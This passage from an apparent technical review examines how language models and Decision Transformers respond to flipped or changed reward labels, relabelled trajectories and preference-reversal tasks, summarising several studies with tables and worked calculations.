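$$\Delta_{\text{LOO}}(\tau^*) = \log \frac{P(\tau^* \mid q, m, \mathcal{M})}{P(\tau^* \mid q, m, \mathcal{M}^-)}$$

Here P is the probability that the model writes a given program, q is the problem, m the instructions, $\mathcal{M}$ the ten attempts and $\mathcal{M}^-$ the nine left after removing $\tau^*$. LOO stands for "leave one out". This quantity resembles the marginal value of a context item from the formal analysis, but it measures copying instead of performance. The researchers averaged the log-probabilities over the program's tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

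For the stored attempt with the lowest reward, the value without reward labels was 0.416. Seeing that program therefore made each of its tokens about 52% more likely on average ($e^{0.416} \approx 1.52$). Over a program of 100 tokens, this multiplies to a factor of $e^{41.6}$, or about $10^{18}$. The factor is so large because any exact sequence of 100 tokens is extremely unlikely to begin with. Programs with the same structure as this attempt rose from 0.7% to 3.1% of the samples.

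The value for the highest-reward attempt was only 0.162. So a bad program's probability rose more after the model saw it than a good program's did, probably because the model was less likely to write the bad one unprompted and had more to copy.

### The size of the reward effect

Attaching the true rewards lowered the value for the worst attempt from 0.416 to 0.360. Flipping that attempt's reward, so that it appeared to be the best, raised the value to 0.474. The rewards therefore affect the model in the direction that reinforcement learning would predict. Kwon and colleagues put the effect of the flipped reward at about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt ((0.474 − 0.416) / 0.416).

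The 14% figure compares a flipped reward with no reward. For a reward switch, a better comparison is between a high and a low label on the same attempt, because the correct label changes from one to the other at the switch. For the worst attempt, the difference is 0.474 − 0.360 = 0.114, or 27% of the effect of showing the attempt. For the best attempt, it is (0.173 − 0.145)/0.162, or 17%. The reward effect is still smaller than the effect of showing the attempt, but not by as much as 14% suggests. Because it is smaller, correcting the labels on a model's old attempts could be expected to repair its behaviour only to a limited extent.

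Actual repetition gives a more mixed picture. The table shows the percentage of new programs that matched the worst or the best stored attempt.

| What the prompt contained | Matches worst attempt | Matches best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No attempts | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Attempts without rewards | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Attempts with true rewards | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| The same, with this attempt's reward flipped | 3.0 | 1.6 |
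| All rewards set to 0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| True rewards and an instruction to try something different | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| True rewards, with this attempt placed first | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| True rewards, with this attempt placed last | 3.2 | 13.2 |
| True rewards, with five copies of this attempt added | 3.5 | 22.8 |
| True rewards, and a short written thought before answering | 1.3 | 5.7 |

Showing the best attempt without a reward raised the rate by 0.7 points, and adding its true reward raised it by a further 1.2, so on this measure the reward had the larger effect. However, these are small differences between small percentages, and the paper's main text and appendix disagree by about as much as most of the reward effects. The appendix gives 3.6 and 2.4 for the flipped rewards and 14.9 for the best attempt in last place, while the main text gives 3.0, 1.6 and 13.2.

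### Position, repetition and instructions

Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt raised the rate at which the model repeated it from 3.0% to 13.2%, and adding extra copies raised the rate to 22.8%. No change to the rewards had an effect of that size. Kwon and colleagues conclude that an attempt's position matters more than its reward.

But position made almost no difference for the worst attempt, which the model copied between 2.4% and 3.2% of the time wherever it appeared. If the model copied whatever came last, it should have copied the worst attempt more often when it was at the end. The model apparently favours a recent attempt only if the attempt is also good. It may be using the reward or the program itself to distinguish good attempts from bad ones. The researchers didn't try moving an attempt to the end with its reward flipped or removed, so part of the apparent position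 effect could be a reward effect.

Setting all rewards to 0, which marked every stored attempt as a failure, only reduced the share of programs that matched a stored attempt from 30.5% to about 27%. The share was 16.3% when the model was shown no attempts. An instruction to try "a meaningfully different direction from the shown history" left the share at about 30%. Replacing the attempts with written summaries of what had gone wrong lowered it to about 12%, which suggests that the model needs to see the raw attempts to repeat them.

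Two smaller results suggest that the model's use of rewards depends on whether it writes a thought before answering and whether the rewards appear as words or numbers. With a short thought first, it repeated the worst attempt about half as often (1.3% instead of 2.5%) and the best one nearly twice as often (5.7% instead of 3.0%). Flipping the ScienceWorld rewards lowered performance when they appeared as words, from "failure" to "success", but made no visible difference when they appeared as numbers. The weak effect of rewards may therefore partly reflect difficulty with bare numbers. Neither experiment had enough repetitions to settle this.

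### When ignoring the rewards is the right response

A more basic problem with using these experiments as evidence about reward switches, as with the reward-poisoning study, is that they score the model by the true rewards, whatever rewards the prompt shows. Each programming problem also states what the program should do. If a problem asks for a function that sorts a list, and the prompt shows a correct program with a reward of 0 and a broken one with a reward of 1, the best response is to ignore the rewards and write a correct program. The flat result that Kwon and colleagues found could have come from a model that can't learn from rewards or from one that rightly trusts its own reading of the code. They acknowledge that their experiments don't distinguish between a model that can't read the rewards and one that overrides them.

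To imitate a reward switch with the same materials, the researchers would have to flip the rewards and score the model by the flipped rewards, which would mean asking for programs that fail their tests. A task with no obviously right answer would be better, such as Dark Room, where the agent can tell only from the rewards whether the left corner is a good place to be.

The researchers also tested which features of the attempts help. Qwen-3.5-9B averaged 0.245 on MBPP+ with attempts from an earlier run in its prompt. When the researchers interleaved lines from pairs of these programs, most of the results didn't run, but the model still averaged 0.251 with them in its prompt. With attempts at a different problem, its score fell to 0.122. A model that copied broken programs would score close to zero, so the benefit can't come mainly from copying, which complicates the study's account of imitation.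 The model may be picking up what a solution to the problem looks like as it writes its own. If so, the repetition that the study measures is partly a side effect, and it would become harmful only once the old solutions were wrong.

### Evidence that rewards do teach language models something

Song and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from a similar set-up. Within 50 attempts, their GPT-4.1 agent solved 90% of puzzles in the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. Choosing the best of 50 independent attempts solved 49%. Performance dropped when the researchers set all the rewards to 0, and also when they removed the rewards and only asked for something different each time.

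Setting every reward to 0 removes information, but it also marks every attempt as a complete failure. Removing the rewards and changing the instructions at the same time makes it unclear which change mattered. Song and colleagues emphasise a comparison based on the best result so far, which favours an agent that produces varied attempts even if it learns nothing from their scores. They didn't measure performance with flipped rewards. The difference between the two studies could also come from the prompts. The Game of 24 prompt included instructions to beat earlier rewards, whereas the basic prompt for Kwon and colleagues' programming problems contained only the earlier attempts, their success rates and a request for code.

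A better test of learning from rewards uses information the model can't already have. Song and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini the titles of 30 papers that appeared after its training data ended and asked it to write their abstracts. The reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that the model reproduced. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44, and two methods based on the model's written self-criticism scored 0.45 and 0.46. With rewards in its prompt, the model kept improving over 200 rounds and reached 0.59.

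This is hard to explain without the rewards, but the agent may have learned a simpler strategy than working out what the paper said. Longer abstracts recover more of the wording by chance, so it may have learned to write long ones. That would still be learning from rewards, unless the abstracts would have grown longer anyway. An otherwise identical agent with no rewards or flipped rewards would test this, but the experiment didn't include one.

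Song and colleagues also relabelled rewards, this time to measure their effect on a model's attention. They gave Qwen3-32B the same five attempts at a writing task with random rewards of 1 or 10, and measured the model's attention to each attempt. (Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier text influences the next word.) Of 2,048 heads, 597 responded to the reward label, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Among those that responded, 249 attended more to high-reward attempts and 348 to low-reward ones. So the model registers the rewards, as Kwon and colleagues also found, but this doesn't show how much the rewards change what it writes.

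### A task where the rewards matter more

The experiments in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* fall between these two positions. The model sorts customer messages into 77 categories in the Banking77 dataset and 150 in CLINC150, without seeing a list of the categories. After each prediction, it is told whether it was right, and each new prompt includes a random tenth of its past predictions. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B after 10,000 messages.

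| Past predictions in the prompt | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting accuracy) | 17.2% | 24.6% |
| All, without feedback | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| All, with inverted feedback | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| All, with true feedback | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| Only wrong ones | 21.4% | 20.8% |
| Only correct ones | 66.0% | 81.4% |

The paper's figures show considerable gains without feedback or with inverted feedback, although its text describes them as negligible. With inverted feedback, the model kept 38% of its improvement on Banking77 (11.0 of 28.6 points) and 60% on CLINC150 (20.2 of 33.6). Much of the remaining improvement probably comes from seeing the category names, which helps even when the feedback is wrong. A considerable part of the full improvement still depends on the feedback.

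A further experiment removed this shortcut by replacing the category names with meaningless labels such as "label5". The model didn't improve without feedback, but with feedback, using only correct predictions, Llama's accuracy on CLINC150 rose from 0.8% to 27.6%. This suggests that the studies disagree because a language model relies on rewards when it has no other way to tell good attempts from bad ones, and much less when it can judge them from what it already knows. If that is right, the programming problems make language models look less sensitive to rewards than they would be in Dark Room.

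The bottom two rows are less encouraging for an agent whose reward has changed. The model learned well from correct predictions and hardly at all from wrong ones. When the prompt held as much of the history as would fit, rather than a random tenth of it, accuracy ended below 30% on both datasets unless the researchers removed the wrong predictions. After an unannounced reward switch, the first new evidence is all failures, the kind this model used worst. Kwon and colleagues' result with all rewards set to 0 is consistent with this weakness.

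### The older dispute over flipped labels

Researchers had earlier disagreed in a similar way about labelled examples in prompts, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative". In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues found that replacing the correct labels with random ones barely reduced accuracy. Wei, Wei and colleagues replied in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023). They flipped the labels consistently, marking every positive review negative, and found that very large models could learn to give the flipped answers but smaller ones couldn't. Kwon and colleagues see their own results as extending Min and Lyu's finding to rewards.

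The two experiments measure success differently. As *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) points out, random labels test whether a model still gives the original answers, while flipped labels test whether it can adopt a new rule. The random-label test resembles the scoring that Kwon and colleagues used, and the flipped-label test resembles a reward switch. On tasks such as recognising hate speech, every model in that paper learned the flipped rule to some extent, including those with fewer than 1.5 billion parameters.

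*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) argues that small models can't learn flipped labels from examples. Kumar tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks. His main measure, the share of answers correct under both the true and the flipped labels, was zero, but it had to be, because no answer can match two different labels. His accuracy figures are more useful. Llama-3.1-8B classified 90.4% of film reviews correctly without examples. After eight examples with flipped labels, it classified 47.4% correctly and followed the flipped rule in the other 52.6%. Eight examples moved the model about halfway to the flipped rule, despite an instruction to classify the sentiment of each review. A single example had lowered its accuracy by only 5 to 10 points on such tasks, so more than eight might have moved it further. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature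 of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a language model did learn flipped sentiment labels, but needed many more examples to do so than to adopt a persona.

A model can therefore still learn to go against its training, but it needs more evidence to do so. As in Laskin and colleagues' bandit test, however, the outdated preference comes from training, and none of the flipped-label experiments put old successes in the prompt.

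Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, found that examples can easily override what a model knows. He tested six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters on simple questions, such as whether a description fits a dog or a cat. Random labels did little harm, but when all eight examples were labelled "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs fell to 12% or less in every model. In one of the smaller models, the middle layers still identified the right answer nearly every time, but later layers replaced it with the label from the examples.

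For Qwen3-8B, including a single "dog" among the eight labels raised accuracy from 0% to 42%. Ten identical walks to the left corner resemble the prompt without that one different label. If the result carries over from labels to actions, an agent might stay stuck while its prompt shows only one behaviour, then improve sharply after a single example of another. This is only a suggestion, though, because Liu's models had no rewards to learn from.

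### Does copying fade with size?

There is some evidence that small language models repeat the most frequent action in their history regardless of its reward. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 2 models on bandits with ten levers. They gave the models histories in which one lever appeared up to 100 times in a row, whatever reward it gave. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent lever 96% of the time, while the 27-billion-parameter model chose it only 14% of the time, close to the 10% expected by chance.

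The larger model had a different weakness. It strongly favoured the best lever among those it had already tried and explored too little. This could also cause trouble after a reward switch. In the example of fifty good pulls from the formal analysis, suppose the agent always chooses the arm with the higher average in its record, and B's recorded average is 0.1. After the swap, A pays 10% of the time. If the agent keeps pulling it, A's average after n more pulls is

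$$\frac{45 + 0.1n}{50 + n},$$

which is still 0.18 after 450 pulls and never drops below 0.1. Such an agent is using the rewards and isn't just copying frequent actions, but on average it would never switch to B.

Schmied and colleagues also found that the models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases the models chose the greedy action instead of the one their reasoning supported. An agent might therefore write that the left corner no longer gives a reward and still walk left, so a test for stale imitation should score the agent's actions rather than its explanations.

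Larger models may also learn better from rewards in general. In the message-sorting experiments, Qwen2.5 models learned more reliably as they grew larger, up to 72 billion parameters, but the researchers inverted the feedback only for a smaller model. Kwon and colleagues tested small open models and mid-range commercial ones, and note that models above 100 billion parameters remain untested. In their fixed-memory experiment, the stronger models gained more from the stored attempts. GPT-5-mini improved on 39 of its 60 problems, compared with 10 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only two of the 39 counted as reward-sensitive. The experiment therefore gives no sign that stronger models rely more on rewards, although the same problem with ties applies here.

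### From wrong labels to a change midway

All of these relabelling tests use the same labelling rule from the first attempt to the last. A reward switch would put contradictory labels in the prompt, with the same walk to the left corner earning 13 in the early runs and 0 in the later ones. A model might find this easier to notice than labels that are wrong throughout, or it might treat the zeros as noise among many successes. The existing results don't favour either possibility.

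The results do suggest how the agent might recover. Failures seem to have little effect on what a language model repeats, so it would probably be slow to leave the left corner. Its first success in the right corner would then be both a good attempt and the latest one in the prompt, and that combination raised repetition to 13.2% in Kwon and colleagues' test. But the prompt could also contain ten nearly identical old successes, and extra copies of a good attempt increased repetition even more. Recovery could therefore depend on how the agent's designers arrange the prompt. Chronological order should help, whereas drawing attempts at random from the whole history would lose the advantage of recency.

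Kwon and colleagues leave out models trained on reward histories, which they say may respond more strongly to rewards. Their method would need only small changes to test how general-purpose language models handle a switch in the reward rule. The choices should have meaningless names, so that the model can't tell from its own knowledge which is better. The rewards would follow one rule in the first half of the record and the opposite rule in the second, and researchers would score the model by the second rule. A comparison prompt without the first half would show how much the old successes lower the score, and the leave-one-out measure could track whether each old success influences the model less as new evidence arrives.

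## Relabelling stored trajectories with the new reward

After a reward switch, only the reward labels in an agent's stored runs are out of date. An operator who knows the new reward can try to repair them by calculating what each run would have earned under it and replacing the labels. This requires no new experience, as long as the record contains whatever the new reward depends on. In Dark Room, the coordinates are enough. An agent that learns of the switch only from its own rewards can do less, because it doesn't yet know where the new goal is.

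### Two runs and a request for 10

Suppose the record holds two runs. Run L reaches the left goal and run R reaches the right one. Under the old reward, L has a return of 10 and R has a return of 1. The new reward swaps these returns. The operator asks the model for a return of 10.

| | Old labels in the context | New labels in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Model that works out from its context which behaviour earns 10 | Goes left, earns 1 | Goes right, earns 10 |
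| Model whose weights tie 10 to going left | Goes left, earns 1 | Goes left, earns 1 |

A Decision Transformer trained under one reward belongs in the bottom row. In its training data, a return of 10 always went with going left, so it could learn to predict actions without using its context to work out what "10" meant. The behaviour in the top row requires training data that includes tasks in which the same return goes with different behaviour. The alternative is to retrain the weights on the relabelled runs.

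Another simple workaround is to ask the second model for a return of 1. It learned to associate a return of 1 with going right, so it goes right and earns 10. This works because every training run with a return of 1 went right. If the training data also included runs that wandered around and earned 1, the model would mostly wander.

A model could avoid this ambiguity if each label listed a separate return for each objective. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes return-conditioned policies that take a vector of this form as the request. Run L would have the label (10, 1) and run R the label (1, 10), and after the switch the operator would request (1, 10) instead of (10, 1). The weights could stay fixed, but someone would have to think of both goals before training.

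### The actions keep their old meaning

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer takes individual rewards as input, not a requested return, so relabelling its context should help more. In Dark Room, relabelling would remove the contradiction between rewarded and unrewarded visits to the same corner. In the two-armed bandit, fifty old pulls give 88 nats of evidence for arm A. Relabelling them with rewards typical of the new regime would turn this into 88 nats for arm B.

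Relabelling changes the rewards but not the actions, and some models also use the actions as evidence of which arm is better. If an expert in the training contexts pulled the better arm 80% of the time, the fifty stored pulls of A add 69 nats for A, but the corrected rewards outweigh them and the model picks B. If the expert pulled the better arm 90% of the time, the pulls add 110 nats, and the total favours A by 22 nats even though every reward label is now correct. Language models may have a similar problem, since flipping the rewards in their prompts often has little effect.

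### Do Decision Transformers deliver the return they are asked for?

All these repairs assume the model responds to the labels. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, tested this on simulated robots. For each dataset they requested seven evenly spaced returns, from about the bottom 5% of the recorded range to the top 5%, and rescaled them to run from 0 to 100. A model that always achieved 50, whatever return was requested, would miss by 28.6 on average. Decision Transformer missed by 19.5 on average across twelve datasets, and by 7.2 to 37.3 on individual datasets, so the request had some influence but often not much.

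They looked for the cause in a model trained on a four-legged robot. Its first attention layer put most of its weight on the states and very little on the returns-to-go. Whatever return they requested, the model collected reward at nearly the same rate, and the return-to-go ended far below zero. Their design processes the returns separately, so that later layers are more likely to use them. It reduced the average miss to 10.8, but it barely helped on one dataset from a running robot called HalfCheetah, where the miss fell only from 36.9 to 36.3.

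*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) measures the root mean squared error between requested and achieved returns, with requests spanning the whole benchmark scale. A model that always achieved a return of 50 would have an error of about 29. Decision Transformer's error averaged 21.4 over nine datasets, but on HalfCheetah's "medium" dataset it was 29.2, about what we would expect if the request had no effect.

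The design by Tanaka and colleagues did much worse in this second test. On one HalfCheetah dataset its error was 50.2, compared with 30.9 for the ordinary Decision Transformer, whereas Tanaka and colleagues had reported an average miss of 1.8. The likely reason is that their requests stayed within the range of recorded returns. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that training doesn't constrain the response to requests far above that range.

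Adding value estimates can make a model worse at matching the requested return. QT and QCS, two hybrids of Decision Transformer and Q-learning, had average errors of 34.2 and 32.8, although both earn considerably more than Decision Transformer when the requested return is high. Yang and Zhang explain that such methods push the model towards the most valuable actions regardless of the request. This would be a serious drawback after a reward switch, because the model would keep earning high returns under the old reward whatever the operator requested.

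Some newer designs keep no past returns-to-go in the context, so there are none to relabel. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) argues that this history is unnecessary and lowers performance, and keeps only the current return-to-go. An operator can still request a different return from such a model.

### Steering by the old reward

Yang and Zhang's own method, Q-ALIGN DT, trains the model to match the requested return. During training, they raise or lower all the returns-to-go in a window by the same amount and use a Q-function to estimate the value of the actions the model then predicts. The loss penalizes the model when raising the returns-to-go leads to a less valuable action or lowering them leads to a more valuable one. This reduced the average error to 9.0.

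They then changed the reward without changing the weights. They had trained the model on HalfCheetah data in which running faster earned more reward, and the new task was to hold a particular speed. For each target speed, they used linear interpolation to choose the return to request. Returns on this task are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Model | Trained on the new kind of task? | Average return |
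|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | No | −764.6 |
| QCS | No | −1298.7 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | No | −142.3 |
| Prompt-DT, no demonstration | Yes, at many target speeds | −188.4 |
| Prompt-DT, five-step expert demonstration | Yes, at many target speeds | −38.6 |

This applies the trick of asking for 1 to a harder problem. It works here because the old return mostly measures speed, so the operator can translate each new goal into an old return. The operator can't do that in Dark Room, where a low return for reaching the left corner could mean any of the other 80 squares. The test also had no long record of old successes in the context.

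Prompt-DT's results are the best evidence here for training on varied tasks. In its training data, the same return corresponded to different speeds depending on the target, and giving the model a short demonstration of the current task raised its return by about 150. But the demonstration came from an expert on the new task, so the result doesn't show that old runs with corrected labels would work as well.

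### Retraining on the relabelled record

If changing the context isn't enough, the operator can retrain. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show what such training produces with unlimited data. For a requested return g in state s, the model chooses action a with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)}.$$

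Here β(a | s) is how often action a follows state s in the stored trajectories. The fraction compares how likely the return g was after that action with how likely it was overall. Relabelling changes the fraction but not β. If runs L and R are equally common, the probability of going right when the requested return is 10 is 0.5 × 0/0.5 = 0 with the old labels and 0.5 × 1/0.5 = 1 with the new ones.

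When rewards are noisy, a retrained model may still choose badly even with correct labels and unlimited data. Suppose a record of single pulls comes from an agent that chose arm A 90% of the time and arm B otherwise. The arms have since swapped, so A now gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9. The operator relabels every pull with the new rewards, retrains the model, and asks it for a return of 1. Rewarded pulls of A make up 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of the record, and rewarded pulls of B make up the same share. The retrained model therefore picks each arm half the time and averages 0.5 per pull, compared with 0.9 for always choosing B. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that the method can fail whatever return the operator requests. Q-learning on the same relabelled data would compare the arms' average rewards and choose B.

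In a deterministic environment such as Dark Room this problem disappears, but the new goal may be rare in the record. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an upper bound on the performance lost to imperfect training, which includes the factor C/α. Here α is the smallest probability of the requested return in the data, and C is the largest ratio between how often the new policy visits a state and how often that state appears in the data. If 99 of 100 recorded runs go left, C/α is about 1 for a request that leads left and 100/0.01 = 10,000 for one that leads right. The actual loss may be much smaller than the bound, but a long record of success at the old goal still contains little training data for the new one.

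### When training on wrong labels makes little difference

Experiments with deliberately wrong reward labels suggest that retraining may also change behaviour less than expected. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained five algorithms on 30 datasets of robot tasks. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards multiplied by −1, yet the resulting policies often still performed well under the true reward. They describe Decision Transformer, the only sequence model among the five, as "mostly insensitive to reward quality" on the datasets where longer runs clearly earned more.

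The table shows how many steps, out of a maximum of 1,000, a one-legged hopping robot stayed upright. ATAC and CQL are value-based algorithms. The recorded runs lasted 457 steps on average in the first dataset and 197 in the second, which mixes behaviour from several policies.

| Dataset and algorithm | True rewards | Zeros | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, Decision Transformer | 630 | 641 | 639 | 633 |
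| Medium, ATAC | 808 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Mixed policies, Decision Transformer | 935 | 742 | 836 | 826 |
| Mixed policies, CQL | 802 | 25 | 218 | 154 |

Li and colleagues prompted Decision Transformer with a return from the top 10% under whichever labels it had trained on. In the medium dataset, a run's true return is almost proportional to its length, so with negated labels the top 10% are the shortest runs. A model that followed the prompt should have fallen over early, but it stayed upright for as long as it did with the true labels. This result may understate how much the labels matter, because nobody recorded the robot falling on purpose. A short run may look much like a long one until just before the fall, whereas runs to opposite corners differ from the first sideways move.

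Li and colleagues attribute the good results to both the algorithms and the data. Many algorithms that learn from recorded data are pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to actions that could lead outside the data. They prove that with enough pessimism, an algorithm in effect maximises the labelled reward subject to staying within the data, whatever the labels are. They call this a survival instinct. In many datasets, an agent that stays within the data already does most of the task. For example, they built a grid world in which runs that touched lava stopped early and runs that reached a key could continue indefinitely. A pessimistic algorithm favoured the long runs and found the key with all three kinds of wrong reward.

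The proof doesn't cover Decision Transformer, which has no explicit pessimism. Li and colleagues suggest that Decision Transformer may be insensitive to reward labels because it doesn't explicitly maximise returns. When all labels are zero, it just learns to imitate the recorded behaviour.

This robustness becomes a problem after a reward switch, because a model that behaves the same with true and negated labels will keep its old behaviour when the negated labels become the correct ones. Li and colleagues warn that relabelling can't easily correct an unwanted bias in the data. The labels mattered more when the data contained several different ways for the agent to stay within it, as with HalfCheetah, where every run lasts 1,000 steps. Relabelling should therefore work best when the stored trajectories are varied and worst when they are a long series of nearly identical successes.

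### Choosing a goal to suit the run

Hindsight relabelling takes a trajectory and finds a goal that it serves. Hindsight experience replay, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe as a predecessor of return conditioning, relabels each run as if its final state had been the goal. An agent that searches for the new corner and ends up at the top of the room has failed at its task, but its run still demonstrates how to reach the top.

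Two papers extend goal relabelling to other kinds of reward. *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020) treats it as a special case of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) samples candidate tasks at random, computes a run's return on each, and ranks that return against those of earlier runs on the same task. It then relabels the run with the tasks on which it ranks highest. It uses ranks because tasks can have different reward scales. A return of 10 on a task where most runs earn 1 is a better result than a return of 50 where most earn 500.

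Relabelling the ten walks to the left corner with the new reward turns them into failures, whereas hindsight relabelling keeps them as successes at reaching the left corner and states that goal in the label. Training on many runs labelled with their goals can teach a model that what counts as success depends on the current goal, and the single-reward Decision Transformer never had this training. But the training has to happen before the switch or during retraining, and it still leaves the model with ten demonstrations of reaching the left corner and none of reaching the right.

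### Behaviour that nobody recorded

Relabelling cannot make up for behaviour that is missing from the stored trajectories. In the formula from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, an action with β(a | s) = 0 has probability zero whatever the labels are. If the record contains only the ten walks to the left corner, every return becomes 0 after relabelling. For a requested return of 13, the formula then divides zero by zero, and the model's behaviour depends on how it happens to generalise.

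Sometimes the parts of a good run are spread across different stored runs. Suppose one run goes from the centre to the middle of the right-hand wall in four moves, then turns up, away from the new goal in the bottom right corner. Another wanders, reaching the same spot on step 12 and the goal on step 16. After relabelling, their returns are 0 and 5. Joining the first four moves of one to the last four moves of the other would reach the goal on step 8 and earn 13. Q-learning can find this route because it passes values back one step at a time. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return-conditioned imitation can't do this in general, even with unlimited data, because it learns from the returns of whole runs.

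### When the new labels are estimates

Joining pieces of different runs is riskier if the new rewards are only estimates, as they usually are when the new goal is a human preference that nobody can write down as a formula. In *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward model to people's choices between pairs of recorded segments. They then labelled a larger dataset with the model's estimates and trained a policy on it.

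The paper that introduces DTR gives a small example of how an error in the reward model can mislead a value-based method. The reward model values one step at 3 when it is really worth 2. The value-based method then joins parts of two runs to include this step, and ends up with a worse route than the best recorded one. Decision Transformer avoids the mistake by following the best recorded run. DTR combines the two approaches. Its training begins mostly as imitation, and the weight on the Q-function's estimates increases steadily.

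On nine robot datasets, DTR averaged 82.9, compared with 67.5 for a Decision Transformer trained on labels from learned rewards. The scores Yang and Zhang list for Decision Transformer with the true rewards average 76.2. The setups differ, but the gap suggests that estimated labels lower the score. Tu and colleagues didn't train a Decision Transformer on zeros or random labels, so we can't tell how much of the 67.5 came from human preferences and how much from good behaviour in the data. They also scored every policy by the original reward, so their results don't show whether new preferences could redirect a policy towards a different goal.

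DTR would also have difficulty detecting a later change in preferences. The deployed policy receives no rewards from the environment, so Tu and colleagues reduce the return-to-go by a fixed amount at every step, whether the policy is succeeding or failing. A second change would not affect the policy until someone collected new comparisons, relabelled the data and trained again.

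## Preference-reversal and goal-switch tests

Relabelling helps an operator who already knows that the reward has changed. An agent in deployment often has to learn this from feedback, and preference reversals, in which the better option becomes the worse one, are a simple test of whether it can. Even an agent that has been told about the change may carry on as before. Goal-switch tests check for this by stating the change in the instructions.

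### Two options that trade places

*Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) describes a version of the standard reversal task from animal research. Only one of two spouts gives water, and the animal can try either at each step. Once it has collected 75% of the rewards in the last 15 steps, the spouts swap roles without any signal. A session has three reversals in roughly 100 steps.

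Making the swap depend on performance is a useful precaution because it means the animal had learned the old rule. An agent that never learned a rule can't fail by continuing to follow it.

Suppose option A has just stopped giving rewards, option B now gives one every time, and the subject's next eight choices are A, A, A, B, B, A, B, B. It makes four errors. The first was unavoidable because nothing had yet shown that the rule had changed. The next two are perseverative errors, meaning the subject kept choosing the old option after evidence against it. The last is a lapse after it had found the new rule. Two other measures track the response to single outcomes. The win-stay rate is how often the subject repeats a rewarded choice (here two times out of three), and the lose-shift rate is how often it switches after an unrewarded one (two out of four). Stale imitation should produce perseverative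 errors and a low lose-shift rate. An agent that chooses at random also makes many errors, but both its rates are about one half.

When payoffs are certain, the best strategy is to stay after every win and shift after every loss. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) compared people and macaques on such a task. People switched after 96.2% of unrewarded choices and macaques after 70.7%. If the chance of switching were the same after every loss, people would make about 0.04 perseverative errors per reversal and macaques about 0.41. When payoffs are noisy, switching less often after losses can be better, because a single loss is weak evidence of a change.

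### Language models that predict people but don't switch

Before transformers became the main models in this research, recurrent networks could adapt to bandit problems with changing rewards while their weights stayed fixed. Researchers trained the networks on many related problems, and the networks learned to adjust their choices through an internal state carried from one step to the next. Most recent tests use language models instead, with very uneven results.

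In *S1CogBench*, Hou (2026) tested seven open models and one commercial model on a two-option bandit with changing rewards. A random player would pick the better option half the time. Nox, a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for quick decisions, picked it 69.0% of the time, about the same as the benchmark's reference player (68.8%). Llama-3.1-8B picked it 57.1% of the time and Qwen3.5-4B 50.5%, while Intern-Decision, a version of Qwen3.5-4B fine-tuned for decisions, scored 65.6%. These averages don't show why the weaker models failed. A model near 50% may have kept choosing an option after it stopped being the better one, or may never have learned which was better.

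The same problem affects card sorting, a classic test in which the player must infer a sorting rule that changes without warning. In Hou's version, the best open model sorted 32.1% of cards correctly, against 25% for guessing, so the open models had barely learned any rule that they could then fail to abandon. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that a language model made more perseverative errors than other errors in every variant of the task. That is not enough to show stale imitation, because even an ideal player follows the old rule once after each change and makes few other mistakes. The number of perseverative errors per change would be more informative.

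Minitaur scored lowest on Hou's bandit, at 49.0%, no better than an agent that picks the same option every time. Yet its developers had fine-tuned it on records of human choices, and it predicted people's card-sorting choices better than any other model in the benchmark. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found a similar weakness in Centaur, another language model fine-tuned on human choices. Although Centaur's training data included a task with several reversals, it struggled on a two-armed bandit with one reversal. On average over 32 runs, it shifted only weakly away from the option that had stopped giving rewards, and in some runs it didn't shift at all.

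In the same paper, a baseline that just repeats earlier choices predicted behaviour on the reversal task reasonably well, because switches are rare. In the water-spout task, a perfect subject changes spouts about three times in 100 steps, so a model that always predicts a repeat is right about 97% of the time. The few switches can still contribute a lot to the training loss, but people and animals sometimes switch at odd moments, which makes their switches hard to predict. A model trained to imitate them may therefore learn to repeat choices much better than it learns when to switch.

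### Inferring a new rule from one example

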